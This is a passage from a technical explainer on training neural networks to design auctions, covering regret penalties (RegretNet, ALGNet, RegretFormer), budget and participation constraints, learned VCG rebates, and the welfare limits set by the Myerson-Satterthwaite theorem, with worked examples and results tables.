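After training, Dütting and colleagues measured regret with a much more thorough search than the one used in training. They ran 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the largest gain. The table shows results from 2020 and 2021. The optimal auction is known for the first five rows. For the next three, the baseline is the best auction that Sandholm and Anton Likhodedov had found in 2015 by searching families of truthful auctions. For the last two, the baseline is a separate Myerson auction for each item, which becomes optimal as the number of bidders grows. Unless noted, a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Regret is the average per bidder.

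| Setting | Comparison revenue | RegretNet revenue | RegretNet regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 | < 0.001 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values 4 to 16 and 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 | < 0.001 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values adding up to at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 | < 0.001 |
| 1 bidder who wants only one of 2 items, values 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 | < 0.001 |
| 1 bidder who wants only one of 2 items, values 2 to 3 | 2.137 | 2.137 | < 0.001 |
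| 2 bidders, 2 items, values 0 to 1 | 0.862 | 0.878 | < 0.001 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, values 1 to 2, pair worth up to 1 more or less than the sum | 2.765 | 2.860 | < 0.001 |
| The same, but the second bidder's values run from 1 to 5 | 4.209 | 4.269 | < 0.001 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items, values 0 to 1 | 5.310 | 5.541 | < 0.002 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items, values 0 to 1 | 6.716 | 6.778 | < 0.005 |

RegretNet, with no auction theory built in, came within 1% of the optimal revenue in all five cases where the optimum is known. Its allocation rules resembled the optimal ones, with somewhat blurred boundaries. In two of those cases it earned more than the optimum, which no truthful auction can do, and the excess comes from its remaining regret.

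Regret may also explain the gains in the other rows, though Dütting and colleagues thought this very unlikely for two bidders and two items. Regret was worth only about 0.7% of revenue in the first row, while the gains over the earlier auctions were between 1.4% and 3.4%. That comparison assumes that the same regret raises revenue by a similar amount in different auctions. It does little to rule out regret as the explanation in the last row, where RegretNet's advantage is 0.9% and the ceiling on regret is five times higher. The figures in the last column also cover only the lies that the search found.

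### ALGNet: one score and a network that lies

When one auction has both higher revenue and higher regret than another, it is not clear which is better. RegretNet's loss isn't a consistent way to compare them, because its weights change during training. In *Auction learning as a two-player game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) introduced ALGNet, which replaces it with a loss that doesn't change during training and can also be used as a score for comparing auctions.

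The score measures how much revenue a seller could keep after removing the regret. Suppose a single-buyer auction has average revenue P and average regret R. The seller can list every outcome the auction can assign, together with its payment, cut all the payments by a fraction η, and let the buyer choose from the list. The new auction is truthful because the buyer's report no longer affects the prices.

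Now consider a buyer who used to pay p and whose regret was r. At the old prices, switching to another outcome could gain this buyer at most r. The discount on the old outcome is ηp, and the discount on a cheaper outcome is smaller. The buyer therefore switches only if the new outcome's old price was at least p − r/η. Averaging over buyers, the seller earns at least

(1 − η) × (P − R/η).

This is largest at η = √(R/P), where it equals (√P − √R)².

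Because of the square roots, a small regret can lower the guaranteed truthful revenue by much more than the regret itself. In the first row of the table, P is 0.554 and the measured R is below 0.001, or 0.2% of revenue. At R = 0.001, the guaranteed truthful revenue is 0.508, which is 8% below P. The guarantee is cautious here, since a truthful auction can earn 0.550.

ALGNet minimises

−(√P − √R) + R.

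The first part raises the score. The slope of √R is about 16 at R = 0.001 but only 0.5 at R = 1, so √R alone would penalize increases in large regrets only weakly. The added R keeps the total slope above 1. For the toy seller, P and R are equal, so the square roots cancel and the loss is simply x. The minimum is at a = 0 from the start, with no multiplier to adjust. The designer avoids the compute-heavy search for good starting weights and schedules that RegretNet needs.

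The derivation above doesn't carry over directly to several bidders, because two bidders choosing from their own price lists may choose the same item. The score is still a demanding test of the results for larger auctions. With three bidders, RegretNet's total regret is below 3 × 0.002 = 0.006. At that upper limit its score is 5.18, less than the 5.310 from separate Myerson auctions, which have no regret. To match them, RegretNet's regret would have to be at most about 0.0008 per bidder. With five bidders, it would have to be at most about 0.00003 per bidder, while the published upper limit is 0.005.

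The second change reduces the computation needed to search for misreports. Rahme and colleagues replaced the inner loop with another neural network, the Misreporter, which takes a value profile and outputs a misreport for every bidder. It learns a general rule for misreporting instead of searching afresh in each profile. For the toy seller, that rule would be to report 0 whatever the bidder's value.

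*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes the result as a game between two networks, the Misreporter and the Auctioneer. Each round updates the Misreporter's parameters to raise the bidders' utility from lying in the current auction. It also updates the Auctioneer's parameters to lower the loss above, with R computed from the Misreporter's current lies instead of the best possible ones. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither network can improve its own objective while the other stays fixed. Generative adversarial networks, which pit a network that produces fake images against one that detects them, have a similar structure, but their game is zero-sum. This one is not, because the Auctioneer's loss also contains revenue and the utility from telling the truth, neither of which enters the Misreporter's objective.

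Rahme and colleagues reported auctions that matched or improved on earlier ones. Their method uses less computation, but it may miss a lie that benefits only a rare type, because such a lie has little influence on a network trained on average utility. RegretNet instead searches for lies separately at each sampled profile.

### RegretFormer: setting the regret in advance

ALGNet removes most of the tuning, but the designer still can't set a particular level of regret. In RegretNet, the level depends on the initial λ, the initial ρ and the rate at which ρ grows. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* that raising any of these lowers regret by an unpredictable amount. For example, total regret in the published results is at most about 0.1% of revenue with three bidders and ten items, and at most about 0.4% with five bidders.

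Their alternative is to fix a regret budget, R_max, as a share of revenue and maximise revenue within it. The loss is −P + λR, where P is total revenue, R is total regret and a single λ covers all bidders. After each step on the network parameters, the multiplier changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + s × [log(R/P) − log(R_max)]),

where s is a step size. This is called dual gradient descent. The multiplier rises when regret is over budget and falls when it is under, so training uses up the allowance instead of driving regret to zero.

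A seller could post a price of 0.5 to the same single buyer and add a surcharge equal to a fraction b of the amount by which the report exceeds 0.5. Revenue is then 0.25 + b/8 and regret is b/8. With a fixed weight on regret, the best b again jumps from 1 to 0 as the weight passes 1. With a regret budget of 1% of revenue, the multiplier pushes b towards 0.02 from either side. Revenue is then about 0.2525, compared with 0.25 for the truthful posted price.

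The logarithms make the upward and downward corrections closer in size. Suppose the budget is 0.1% of revenue. If regret is 2%, the plain difference is 0.019, and if regret is 0.05%, it is −0.0005, so the upward correction would be 38 times as strong as the downward one. With logarithms, the two corrections are 3.0 and −0.69.

A tight budget at the start can trap the network in a mechanism that earns nothing and has no regret, like the toy seller at a = 0. Ivanov and colleagues therefore start with a loose budget and multiply it by a constant below 1 at each update until it reaches the target. A budget that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each time reaches 0.1% after 22 updates. They used the same budget settings and schedule in all their experiments, whereas RegretNet's original loss needed separate tuning for each experiment.

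Ivanov and colleagues introduced RegretFormer, a network architecture that is independent of the loss. RegretNet treats the reports as one long list, so swapping two bidders can change the outcome, and a network trained on three bidders can't handle four. RegretFormer uses attention layers, as modern language models do, to compute each bid's features from the other bids for the same item and from the same bidder. The outcome doesn't depend on the order of bidders or items, and one trained network can handle different numbers of them. Using the same budgets, Ivanov and colleagues trained RegretFormer, RegretNet and another network that ignores order, and RegretFormer consistently earned the most revenue.

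Equal regret budgets make a comparison fair only if the misreport search works equally well on every network. If the search missed more profitable misreports against RegretFormer, that network's extra revenue could come from undetected regret. To check, Ivanov and colleagues tested each network against the misreports found for another one, and the ranking stayed the same.

### Penalty-based training in 2025 and 2026

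Designers still use RegretNet's original scheme. In their review of learned mechanisms, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe regret penalties as a flexible baseline for auctions with many items, with a guarantee that is empirical, not proved. *Hybrid Advertising in the Sponsored Search* (2025) trains its auction network, HRegNet, with an augmented Lagrangian, a misreport search for each batch and multiplier updates at fixed intervals. The main difference from RegretNet is that HRegNet measures regret for two groups of participants, of sizes m and n, and needs m + n multipliers.

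*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) applies the same method to federated learning, in which many data owners train a shared model without handing over their data. The owners sell some of their privacy, so they have a reason to overstate what it costs them. The loss of its network, MFG-RegretNet, contains both the linear and the squared regret terms, along with a penalty for owners who would do better by staying out. The loss also includes a baseline for the value obtained and a term that ties the network to a mean-field approximation, in which each owner faces the average behaviour of a large crowd. The paper reports results at a maximum ρ of 100 and a misreport step size of 0.01. It acknowledges that the truthfulness result is sensitive to both, the same weakness that Ivanov and colleagues criticised in RegretNet four years earlier.

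*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses a fixed tolerance, which is closer to the regret budget. It studies single-item auctions where one bidder's value carries information about another's. Its version of RegretNet tolerates regret of up to 0.0001, an absolute amount and not a share of revenue. After training, the paper keeps only the allocation network, because with one item the allocation rule largely determines which payments make honesty optimal. It suggests that three or more bidders may require much more training.

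*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) changes the objective as well as the weights. For auctions of bundles, it minimises

−log(1 + Obj) + Σ over c of w_c × G_c,

where Obj is the economic goal, such as a mixture of revenue and welfare. Each G_c measures the violation of one requirement, and a controller adjusts its weight w_c during training. Regret is one of these requirements, and a target for fairness between bidders can be another. There is no squared term.

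With the logarithm alone, the toy seller's loss becomes −log(1 + x) + w × x, which is lowest at x = 1/w − 1 for weights between 2/3 and 1. As w rises from 2/3 to 1, regret falls smoothly from 0.5 to 0, reaching 0.25 at w = 0.8, instead of jumping at a single point. The logarithm also makes a given gain in the objective matter less as the objective grows. Raising the objective by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.065 when the objective is 0.5, but by only 0.015 when it is 5.5. A weight that suits a small auction would therefore penalize regret more heavily, relative to revenue, in a large one, which is one reason to let the controller change it.

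## Participation: building individual rationality in or penalising its violation

Regret measures what an agent can gain by lying, but an agent can also refuse to take part. A designer can remove the incentive to refuse by limiting what the payment network can charge, as RegretNet does. Alternatively, the designer can leave payments unrestricted and add a penalty to the loss whenever a truthful agent would have done better by staying out.

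### Payments as a fraction of reported value

RegretNet charges each bidder a fraction, between 0 and 1, of its reported expected value, so a truthful bidder never expects a loss. This holds for every list of reports and every setting of the parameters, including their random initial values, so Dütting and colleagues needed no term for individual rationality in the training objective.

The formula does little to limit the designer's choice of auction. In any auction that satisfies ex post IR, a bidder pays at most the reported value of what it gets, because the report might be truthful. Unless the auction pays money to bidders, each payment is therefore some fraction of that value, and the network can learn the fraction.

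The payment is an average over a lottery. In the earlier example, Ana reports 0.8, wins the painting with probability 0.67 and pays 0.32. If the seller collected the 0.32 before drawing the winner, Ana would always pay it but get nothing a third of the time. The seller can instead charge her 0.32/0.67 = 0.48 only if she wins. Her average payment stays the same, and she never pays more than the painting is worth to her.

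*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* extends this rule to bundles. Suppose a bidder has a 40% chance of getting a bundle it values at 1 and a 40% chance of getting one it values at 0.5, and the network sets an expected payment of 0.3. The bidder's expected value is 0.6, so it pays half the reported value of whichever bundle it gets, and nothing if it gets none. However, turning the network's probabilities into a lottery can change the outcomes bidders face, so low regret for the network doesn't guarantee low regret for the lottery, and the designer has to measure regret again.

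### Where a fraction of value is the wrong limit

RegretNet's payment formula enforces ex post IR even when the designer needs only interim IR. For example, two different auctions are Bayesian IC when two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, the winner pays half its report, so a bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.4 when it wins. In the second, both bidders pay half the square of their reports, win or lose, so the same bidder always pays 0.32. Its average payment is the same in both auctions, but if it has only 0.35 in cash, it can afford only the second. RegretNet can't represent the second auction because its formula charges each bidder a fraction of the reported value of its allocation, which is zero for a loser.

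Payments may also have to meet other conditions, such as a budget limit. A bidder with a value of 0.9 and a budget of 0.3 who is charged 0.6 of the value would owe 0.54, which is over budget. Charging a fraction of the value or the budget, whichever is smaller, would prevent this. It wouldn't ensure that the users of a footbridge together cover its cost, because that condition depends on several payments at once. If a mechanism must be both efficient and truthful in dominant strategies, its payments must have the form that Groves described, which leaves no free fraction to learn.

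Finally, the formula assumes that staying out is worth zero. If Ana could gain 0.2 by buying a similar painting elsewhere, she would leave an auction that gave her 0.1. A fixed outside value like this only moves the limit, but sometimes the value of staying out depends on the mechanism. Suppose Ana and Ben run rival firms and bid for a patent, and Ana loses 0.3 if Ben gets it. If she stays out, she expects to lose 0.3 times the probability that the mechanism then gives Ben the patent. That probability changes whenever training changes the allocation network. The same problem arises when a mechanism can punish agents who stay out.

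### The penalty, and a fee that some buyers would refuse

Feng, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018), in *Deep Learning for Revenue-Optimal Auctions with Budgets*, let the payment network output any non-negative number. A truthful bidder can then lose money, and an interim IR penalty measures how much:

irpᵢ = E over tᵢ of [max{0, −Uᵢ(tᵢ, tᵢ)}]

Here Uᵢ(tᵢ, tᵢ′) is the utility that a bidder of type tᵢ expects when it reports tᵢ′ and the others report truthfully. The ex post version uses the utility at each profile of types, so it also counts bidders with negative utility at some profiles and positive utility at others. In the auction where every bidder pays half the square of its report, the interim penalty is zero, but the ex post penalty is ∫₀¹ (1 − v) × v²/2 dv = 1/24, or about 0.042 per bidder.

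This penalty depends only on the truthful report, so unlike regret it needs no search for the best lie. The interim version needs an estimate of each type's average utility, which Feng and colleagues computed from sampled rivals. Random errors in that estimate don't cancel out, because the maximum in the penalty counts only apparent losses. A type that exactly breaks even will therefore seem to lose a little, which makes the estimated penalty too high.

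A small average penalty can still mean that many agents would refuse. Suppose a seller always gives an item to one buyer, whose value v is uniform between 0 and 1, and charges a fee t whatever the buyer reports. Regret is zero, because the report changes nothing. A buyer with a value below t loses t − v, so the mean violation is

∫₀ᵗ (t − v) dv = t²/2.

At t = 0.1 the mean violation is only 0.005, yet 10% of buyers would refuse to take part, which would lower the seller's revenue from 0.1 to 0.09.

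The mean violation doesn't determine how many agents would refuse. If every buyer valued the item at 0.5 and the fee were 0.505, the mean violation would again be 0.005, but nobody would buy. A designer therefore also needs to count the truthful agents who would lose by taking part. Small violations of IR are harder to excuse than small regrets, because an agent can refuse a bad deal without the effort of finding a profitable misreport.

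The fee also shows why this penalty can be slow to work in training. With a linear penalty of weight λ, the loss is −t + λt²/2, which is lowest at t = 1/λ. A weight of 10 gives a fee of 0.1, and a weight of 100 gives a fee of 0.01, but no finite weight brings the fee to zero. When t is near zero, few buyers lose and each loses almost nothing, so raising the fee adds much more revenue than penalty.

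The augmented Lagrangian raises λ by ρ × t²/2 after each round, so the increases shrink as the fee falls. If training finds the best fee in every round and ρ is 1, it takes about 670 rounds to bring the fee down to 0.1 and about 670,000 to bring it down to 0.01. The earlier toy seller, whose regret grew in proportion to revenue, reached zero in two or three rounds.

### Bidders with private budgets

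Feng and colleagues needed the penalty because they studied bidders with private budgets, which are common in auctions for land and radio spectrum. Each bidder's type then consists of a value and a budget, and the bidder can misreport either. A bidder who is charged more than its budget gets a utility of minus infinity.

This breaks the usual definition of regret, so they added a filter:

rgtᵢ = E over tᵢ of [max over tᵢ′ of χ(Pᵢ(tᵢ′) ≤ bᵢ) × (Uᵢ(tᵢ, tᵢ′) − Uᵢ(tᵢ, tᵢ))]

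Pᵢ(tᵢ′) is the average payment of a bidder who reports tᵢ′, bᵢ is the bidder's true budget, and χ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If Ana's budget is 0.3, a false report that would make her pay 0.4 on average counts as a gain of zero, even if it would often win her the item.

The truthful report can also lead to a payment over budget, which has its own penalty:

bcpᵢ = E over tᵢ of [max{0, Pᵢ(tᵢ) − bᵢ}]

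This condition limits only the average payment, so a single payment could still exceed the budget. Feng and colleagues rely on a theorem by Mallesh Pai and Rakesh Vohra, which states that for any Bayesian IC auction that meets the average condition, there is another with the same revenue in which no payment exceeds the bidder's reported budget.

With R for average revenue, the full training loss is

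Training minimises −R + Σ over i of [λ_rgt,i × rgtᵢ + λ_irp,i × irpᵢ + λ_bcp,i × bcpᵢ] + (ρ/2) × Σ over i of [rgtᵢ² + irpᵢ² + bcpᵢ²], where R is revenue, rgtᵢ is bidder i's regret (the gain from misreporting), irpᵢ and bcpᵢ are the bidder's violations of individual rationality and of the budget constraint, the λ terms are Lagrange multipliers, and ρ sets the weight on the squared violations.

Each bidder has three multipliers, which start at zero and follow RegretNet's update rule. To estimate regret, the program draws random misreports for each type and keeps the most profitable one, instead of improving a single misreport by gradient ascent.

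The same method covers auctions in which the seller demands a bond equal to the reported budget. Bidders then can't overstate their budgets, so the filter removes those misreports. Requiring that bidders gain nothing from the remaining misreports is a weaker condition called conditional IC.

The table shows results on new profiles. Regret, the IR penalty and the budget penalty are averages per bidder, ex post in the dominant-strategy rows and interim in the Bayesian rows.

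| Setting | Form of IC | Known optimum | Learned revenue | Regret | IR penalty | Budget penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 1 item, value and budget 0 to 1 | Dominant-strategy | 0.192 | 0.196 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 2 bidders, 1 item, values 1 to 10, one bidder with a budget of 4 | Dominant-strategy, conditional | 4.664 | 4.638 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 2 bidders, 4 identical items, values and budgets 0 to 1 | Dominant-strategy | None | 0.709 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
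| 2 bidders who each want one of 2 items, values and budgets 0 to 1 | Dominant-strategy | None | 0.287 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The second setting again | Bayesian, conditional | 4.847 | 4.788 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 bidders, 1 item, values 0 to 1, budgets 0.22 or 0.42 | Bayesian | 0.342 | 0.348 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Learned revenue is within about 2% of the optimum in every setting where the optimum is known. In the two settings where it is unknown, learned revenue is higher than that of the earlier auctions Feng and colleagues chose for comparison. Learned revenue exceeds the optimum in the first and last rows, which is impossible for an auction that meets all the conditions. The violations could explain this, but so could chance, since the test sets held only 5,000 and 1,000 profiles.

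Feng and colleagues describe the IR violations as very small, but they report only averages. If the losses in the first row were spread as in the fee example, a mean loss of 0.002 would correspond to a fee of 0.063, and about 6% of bidders would refuse to take part.

### Exact truthfulness with a penalty for refusals

If the goal is efficiency, the designer can make truthfulness exact and leave participation to the penalty. Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions*, used this approach. Their mechanism always chooses the allocation k* with the highest total reported value, and agent i pays

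tᵢ = h(θ₋ᵢ) − Σ over j ≠ i of vⱼ(k*),

where θ₋ᵢ is the list of the others' reports. In the VCG mechanism, h is the highest total value the others could reach without agent i. Any other function of the others' reports also keeps the mechanism truthful and efficient, so a neural network can learn h without any regret penalty.

Tacchetti and colleagues had public auctions in mind, such as those for radio spectrum, in which payments serve only to keep bidders honest. They trained the network to collect as little as possible, with penalties for deficits and for truthful agents who lose:

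Σ over auctions of [Σᵢ tᵢ + λ_b × (min{Σᵢ tᵢ, 0})² + λ_r × Σᵢ (min{vᵢ(k*) − tᵢ, 0})²]

Both weights are fixed at 100. Because the penalties are squared, small violations add almost nothing to the loss. When a single auction's total payment s is negative, it contributes s + 100s² to the loss. This is lowest at s = −0.005, so a tiny deficit gives a lower loss than an exact balance.

With a single item, the participation and deficit penalties push h in opposite directions. Suppose agent i's highest rival reports x. If agent i wins, its utility is vᵢ − h(x). If it loses, the mechanism pays it x − h(x). Its utility is therefore max(vᵢ, x) − h(x), so no agent is worse off for taking part as long as h(x) is at most x, the VCG level. Lowering h below that level makes every agent better off, but it can cause a deficit.

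For example, let h(x) = 0.9x. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana pays 0.45 and Ben receives 0.08, so the mechanism keeps 0.37. If their values are 0.9 and 0.05, Ana pays 0.045 and Ben receives 0.09, so someone has to supply the missing 0.045. Training to collect less money therefore helps participation, and the main constraint is the deficit penalty. Tacchetti and colleagues give the same explanation for finding almost no agents who lost by taking part.

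The experiments used auctions with ten bidders and 8 or 15 objects. The settings included identical objects, different objects of which each bidder wants only one, and objects that can be worth more together. For each profile, the network took as input the rivals' values and the results of smaller auctions among those rivals. It then summed its computations for each rival, so the order and number of rivals didn't matter. Across 2,000 test auctions, payments were at least 60% lower than under VCG, and no auction ran a deficit.

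### Returning part of the VCG payments

The designer can also guarantee IR here by collecting the VCG payments and returning part of the money. To keep agents honest, each agent's rebate must depend only on the other agents' reports. If VCG itself satisfies IR, nonnegative rebates ensure that no agent loses by taking part. The rebates must also total no more than the mechanism collected.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value a painting at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Ana gets it and pays 0.5. Each person then receives a third of the lower of the other two people's values. Ana and Ben receive 0.067 each and Cleo receives 0.167, which is 0.3 in total. The total returned can never exceed the payment. If Cleo's value is 0, the rule returns only a third of the payment. If all three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, it returns two-thirds on average.

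*Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks* (Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar, 2018) trains networks to find the best rebates for agents who each want one object. It connects each agent's output to every report except the agent's own. One version maximises the average rebate, with a squared penalty of weight 1,000 for deficits. The other maximises the share of the payments that the mechanism returns in the worst case, and adds penalties for negative rebates and for falling below that share.

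With three agents and one object, the best linear rebate rules return two-thirds on average and one-third in the worst case. Networks limited to linear rules returned 0.668 and 0.336. A non-linear network returned 0.835 on average, and with ten agents and five identical objects it returned 0.947, compared with 0.880 for the best linear rule. When the objects differ, linear rules cannot guarantee any rebate. With five agents and two different objects, a non-linear network guaranteed 0.454, matching the theoretical optimum.

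Some of these results exceed the theoretical maximum. The linear network's worst-case share was 0.847 with six agents and one object, where the maximum is 0.839, and 0.538 with seven agents and three objects, where the maximum is 0.524. Either the penalty left small deficits or the sampled profiles missed the worst case. Manisha and colleagues report the share returned but not how often the mechanism ran a deficit, so deficits may also explain part of the non-linear networks' advantage. Tacchetti and colleagues rebuilt the average-case method and found that it ran deficits significantly more often than their own networks.

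Tacchetti and colleagues also trained a rebate version of their network, with outputs that can't be negative. It returned more money than their direct version and almost never ran a deficit. A plain network trained on the same task ran more deficits, some as large as half of the VCG payments. Guaranteeing participation therefore didn't rule out deficits, because rebates that exceed the payments collected need an outside subsidy.

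*Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) applies learned rebates to joint decisions such as whether to build a footbridge. A related thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem* (2022), combines a standard network with a generative adversarial network to search for rebates that perform best in the worst case.

### Extra payments when bidders' values are related

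A charge that doesn't depend on the buyer's report, like the one in the fee example, keeps an auction truthful but can drive buyers away. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds such a charge, based only on the other bidders' reports, to each bidder's payment in an affine maximiser auction. Affine maximiser auctions are versions of VCG that give each bidder a weight and each allocation a bonus. Without the added charge, they satisfy dominant-strategy IC and ex post IR whatever the weights and bonuses.

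Sun and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two bidders whose values always add up to 1. If Ana's value is 0.8, Ben's must be 0.2, and a second-price auction charges Ana only 0.2. But the seller can infer Ana's value from Ben's report and charge her another 0.6. An extra charge of max(0, 1 − 2x), where x is the rival's report, always makes the winner pay its full value and costs the loser nothing. An ordinary affine maximiser auction can't do this, because its winner's payment never falls when a rival's value rises.

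The extra charge can be at most the lowest utility the bidder could have, given the others' reports. If Ana's value could be anything between 0 and 1 whatever Ben reports, that lowest utility is zero, so the seller can charge nothing extra. Sun and colleagues proved that the extra charge never raises the maximum revenue when the seller offers a single item without a lottery and the bidders' values are independent. For some correlated values, however, it lets the seller collect the full value of the item, while the best ordinary affine maximiser auction without lotteries collects an arbitrarily small share of it.

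Sun and colleagues define individual rationality (IR) only over profiles that can occur, which is weaker than ex post IR. If Ben reports 0.1 instead of 0.2, Ana pays 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for a painting worth 0.8 to her, while Ben neither gains nor loses. If he reports 0.5, she pays only 0.5. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that bidders who understand these payments might collude.

The training loss is minus revenue plus γ times the total losses of truthful bidders. As in RegretFormer, γ changes during training to bring the participation violation towards a target, here 0.001. It is capped at 20. Training first adjusts the weights, bonuses and extra charges together, using a smooth approximation of the auction. It then adjusts only the extra charges, using the exact auction.

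After training, an opt-out rule can remove the remaining violations. Any bidder with negative utility gets nothing and pays nothing. The rule preserves truthfulness because a report that maximises a bidder's utility u also maximises the larger of u and 0.

The table compares the resulting revenue with that of affine maximiser auctions that can also use lotteries. Each item has a random total value, which is split among the bidders, so one bidder's high value tends to mean lower values for the others.

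| Bidders and items | Link between values | Affine maximiser auction | With extra charges | After opt-outs | IR violation | Samples with a negative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Strong | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.826 | 0.0011 | 2.0% |
| 2 and 5 | Strong | 1.881 | 2.366 | 2.269 | 0.0048 | 3.9% |
| 3 and 10 | Strong | 3.136 | 3.621 | 3.562 | 0.0031 | 1.2% |
| 5 and 5 | Strong | 1.212 | 1.321 | 1.308 | 0.0009 | 0.5% |
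| 5 and 5 | Weak | 1.024 | 1.041 | 1.033 | 0.0005 | 0.8% |

With two bidders and five items, the individual rationality violation is only 0.2% of revenue, but letting bidders opt out costs the seller 4.1%. This is because the seller loses the whole payment of a bidder who leaves to avoid a small loss. Revenue after opt-outs is still 21% higher than without the extra charges. With five bidders and weakly related values, it is only about 1% higher.

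Sun and colleagues also varied the target violation from 0.05 down to 0.0001 in an auction with two bidders and two items. The violation after training stayed close to the target each time. Revenue tended to fall as the target tightened, but it stayed above that of the affine maximiser auction at every target.

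## What truthfulness and participation cost in social welfare

In an ordinary auction, requiring truthfulness and voluntary participation doesn't reduce social welfare, because VCG satisfies both and still picks the allocation with the highest total value. These requirements can reduce welfare when the item's current owner also has private information. Suppose Ben owns the painting and values it at c, while Ana values it at v. A trade raises welfare by v − c, so full efficiency means trading whenever v > c.

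### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism for this trade can have all four of the following properties:

- Bayesian IC
- interim IR
- efficiency, meaning that Ana and Ben trade exactly when v is greater than c
- budget balance, meaning that no outsider has to add money, even on average

The theorem assumes that v and c are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap, so neither trader can be sure that a trade is worthwhile.

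The proof compares what the traders must gain with what the trade creates. Suppose v and c are both uniform between 0 and 1. Under an efficient rule, Ana trades whenever c is below v, which has probability v. In a truthful mechanism, her expected utility rises with her value at a rate equal to her probability of trading, and IR means that it can't start below 0. A value of v must therefore give her at least

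∫₀ᵛ x dx = v²/2,

which averages 1/6. By the same argument, Ben must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but efficient trade creates only

E[max(v − c, 0)] = 1/6.

An outsider has to supply the other 1/6. For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is the integral of (1 − F(x)) × G(x), where F(x) is the probability that Ana's value is below x and G(x) is the probability that Ben's cost is below x. The integral runs from Ana's lowest possible value to Ben's highest possible cost, so the subsidy is positive whenever the intervals overlap. If Ana's value were always above 0.6 and Ben's cost always below 0.4, they would always trade at a fixed price of 0.5, neither would gain from lying or refusing, and no subsidy would be needed.

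The theorem can also fail if each trader has only a few possible types. Suppose Ana's value v is 0.4 or 1 and Ben's cost c is 0 or 0.6, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is efficient except when v is 0.4 and c is 0.6. When they trade, Ana pays 0.4 if Ben's cost is 0 and 1 if it is 0.6, and Ben receives 0.6 if Ana's value is 1 and nothing if it is 0.4. This rule is efficient, truthful in dominant strategies and never leaves a truthful trader worse off than not taking part. On average, Ana pays 0.15 more than Ben receives.

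However, when v is 1 and c is 0, the rule collects 0.4 and pays out 0.6. Ana can always get the painting from a zero-cost Ben by reporting 0.4, so she never pays him more than that. Ben can always sell to a high-value Ana by reporting 0.6, so he never receives less than that. *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks* (Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash, 2022) proves that, even with finitely many types, no efficient dominant-strategy rule for one trade between two traders can balance the budget and ensure that nobody loses in any single case. The only exceptions are cases in which trade is always worthwhile or some type should never trade at all.

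Sankar and colleagues list several impossibility results of this kind and describe deep learning as a way to approximate combinations of properties that cannot all hold exactly. The trained mechanism still has to fall short on one of the four properties, and the penalty weights determine which one and by how much.

### The best truthful rule for one buyer and one seller

A designer who gives up efficiency has to choose which trades to exclude. Letting Ana trade at value v also benefits her at every higher value, because she could report v instead. With uniform values, this lowers the average amount the rule can collect for the trade from v to v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. The same effect on Ben's side raises the average amount the rule must pay from c to 2c. A trade with a gap of d = v − c brings in 2d − 1 on average, so it raises money only if the gap is above 0.5.

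A larger gap is better for both welfare and the budget, so the best rule allows every trade whose gap is at least some minimum t. The density of the gap is 1 − d, and the budget balances when

∫ₜ¹ (2d − 1)(1 − d) dd = 0,

which gives t = 1/4. Welfare is then

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64, or about 0.141.

Requiring truthfulness, participation and a balanced budget together lowers expected welfare by 5/192, or about 16% of the possible 1/6. The probability that a pair trades falls by about 44%, from 1/2 to 9/32, but the lost trades are the least valuable ones. The remaining trades can, for example, take place at the price (v + c)/3 + 1/6.

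Dropping the participation requirement instead doesn't help if the traders are free to leave. VCG is efficient and truthful here but needs a subsidy, which the designer could try to recover through an entry fee. With a fee of 1/8 per trader, Ana comes only if her value is at least 0.5, and Ben only if his cost is at most 0.5. The fees then exactly cover the subsidy, but each trader stays away half the time and welfare is 1/8.

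A posted price of 0.5 gives the same 1/8. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that posted prices are essentially the only rules that satisfy dominant-strategy IC, ex post IR and exact budget balance. Moving from Bayesian to dominant-strategy IC therefore lowers welfare by another 1/64.

### Splitting the difference

The remaining option is to give up truthfulness. Suppose Ana and Ben trade whenever her report is at least his, at the price halfway between the reports. If both report honestly, welfare is the full 1/6, neither loses, and no outsider adds money.

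But both have a reason to lie. If Ana has value v and reports r, and Ben is honest, she expects

∫₀ʳ (v − (r + c)/2) dc = vr − 3r²/4.

If her value is v, her expected gain is v²/4 when she is honest and v²/3 when she reports 2v/3, so lying raises it by a third for every v. Her interim regret is v²/12, which averages 1/36. Ben's regret also averages 1/36, so their total expected regret is 1/18.

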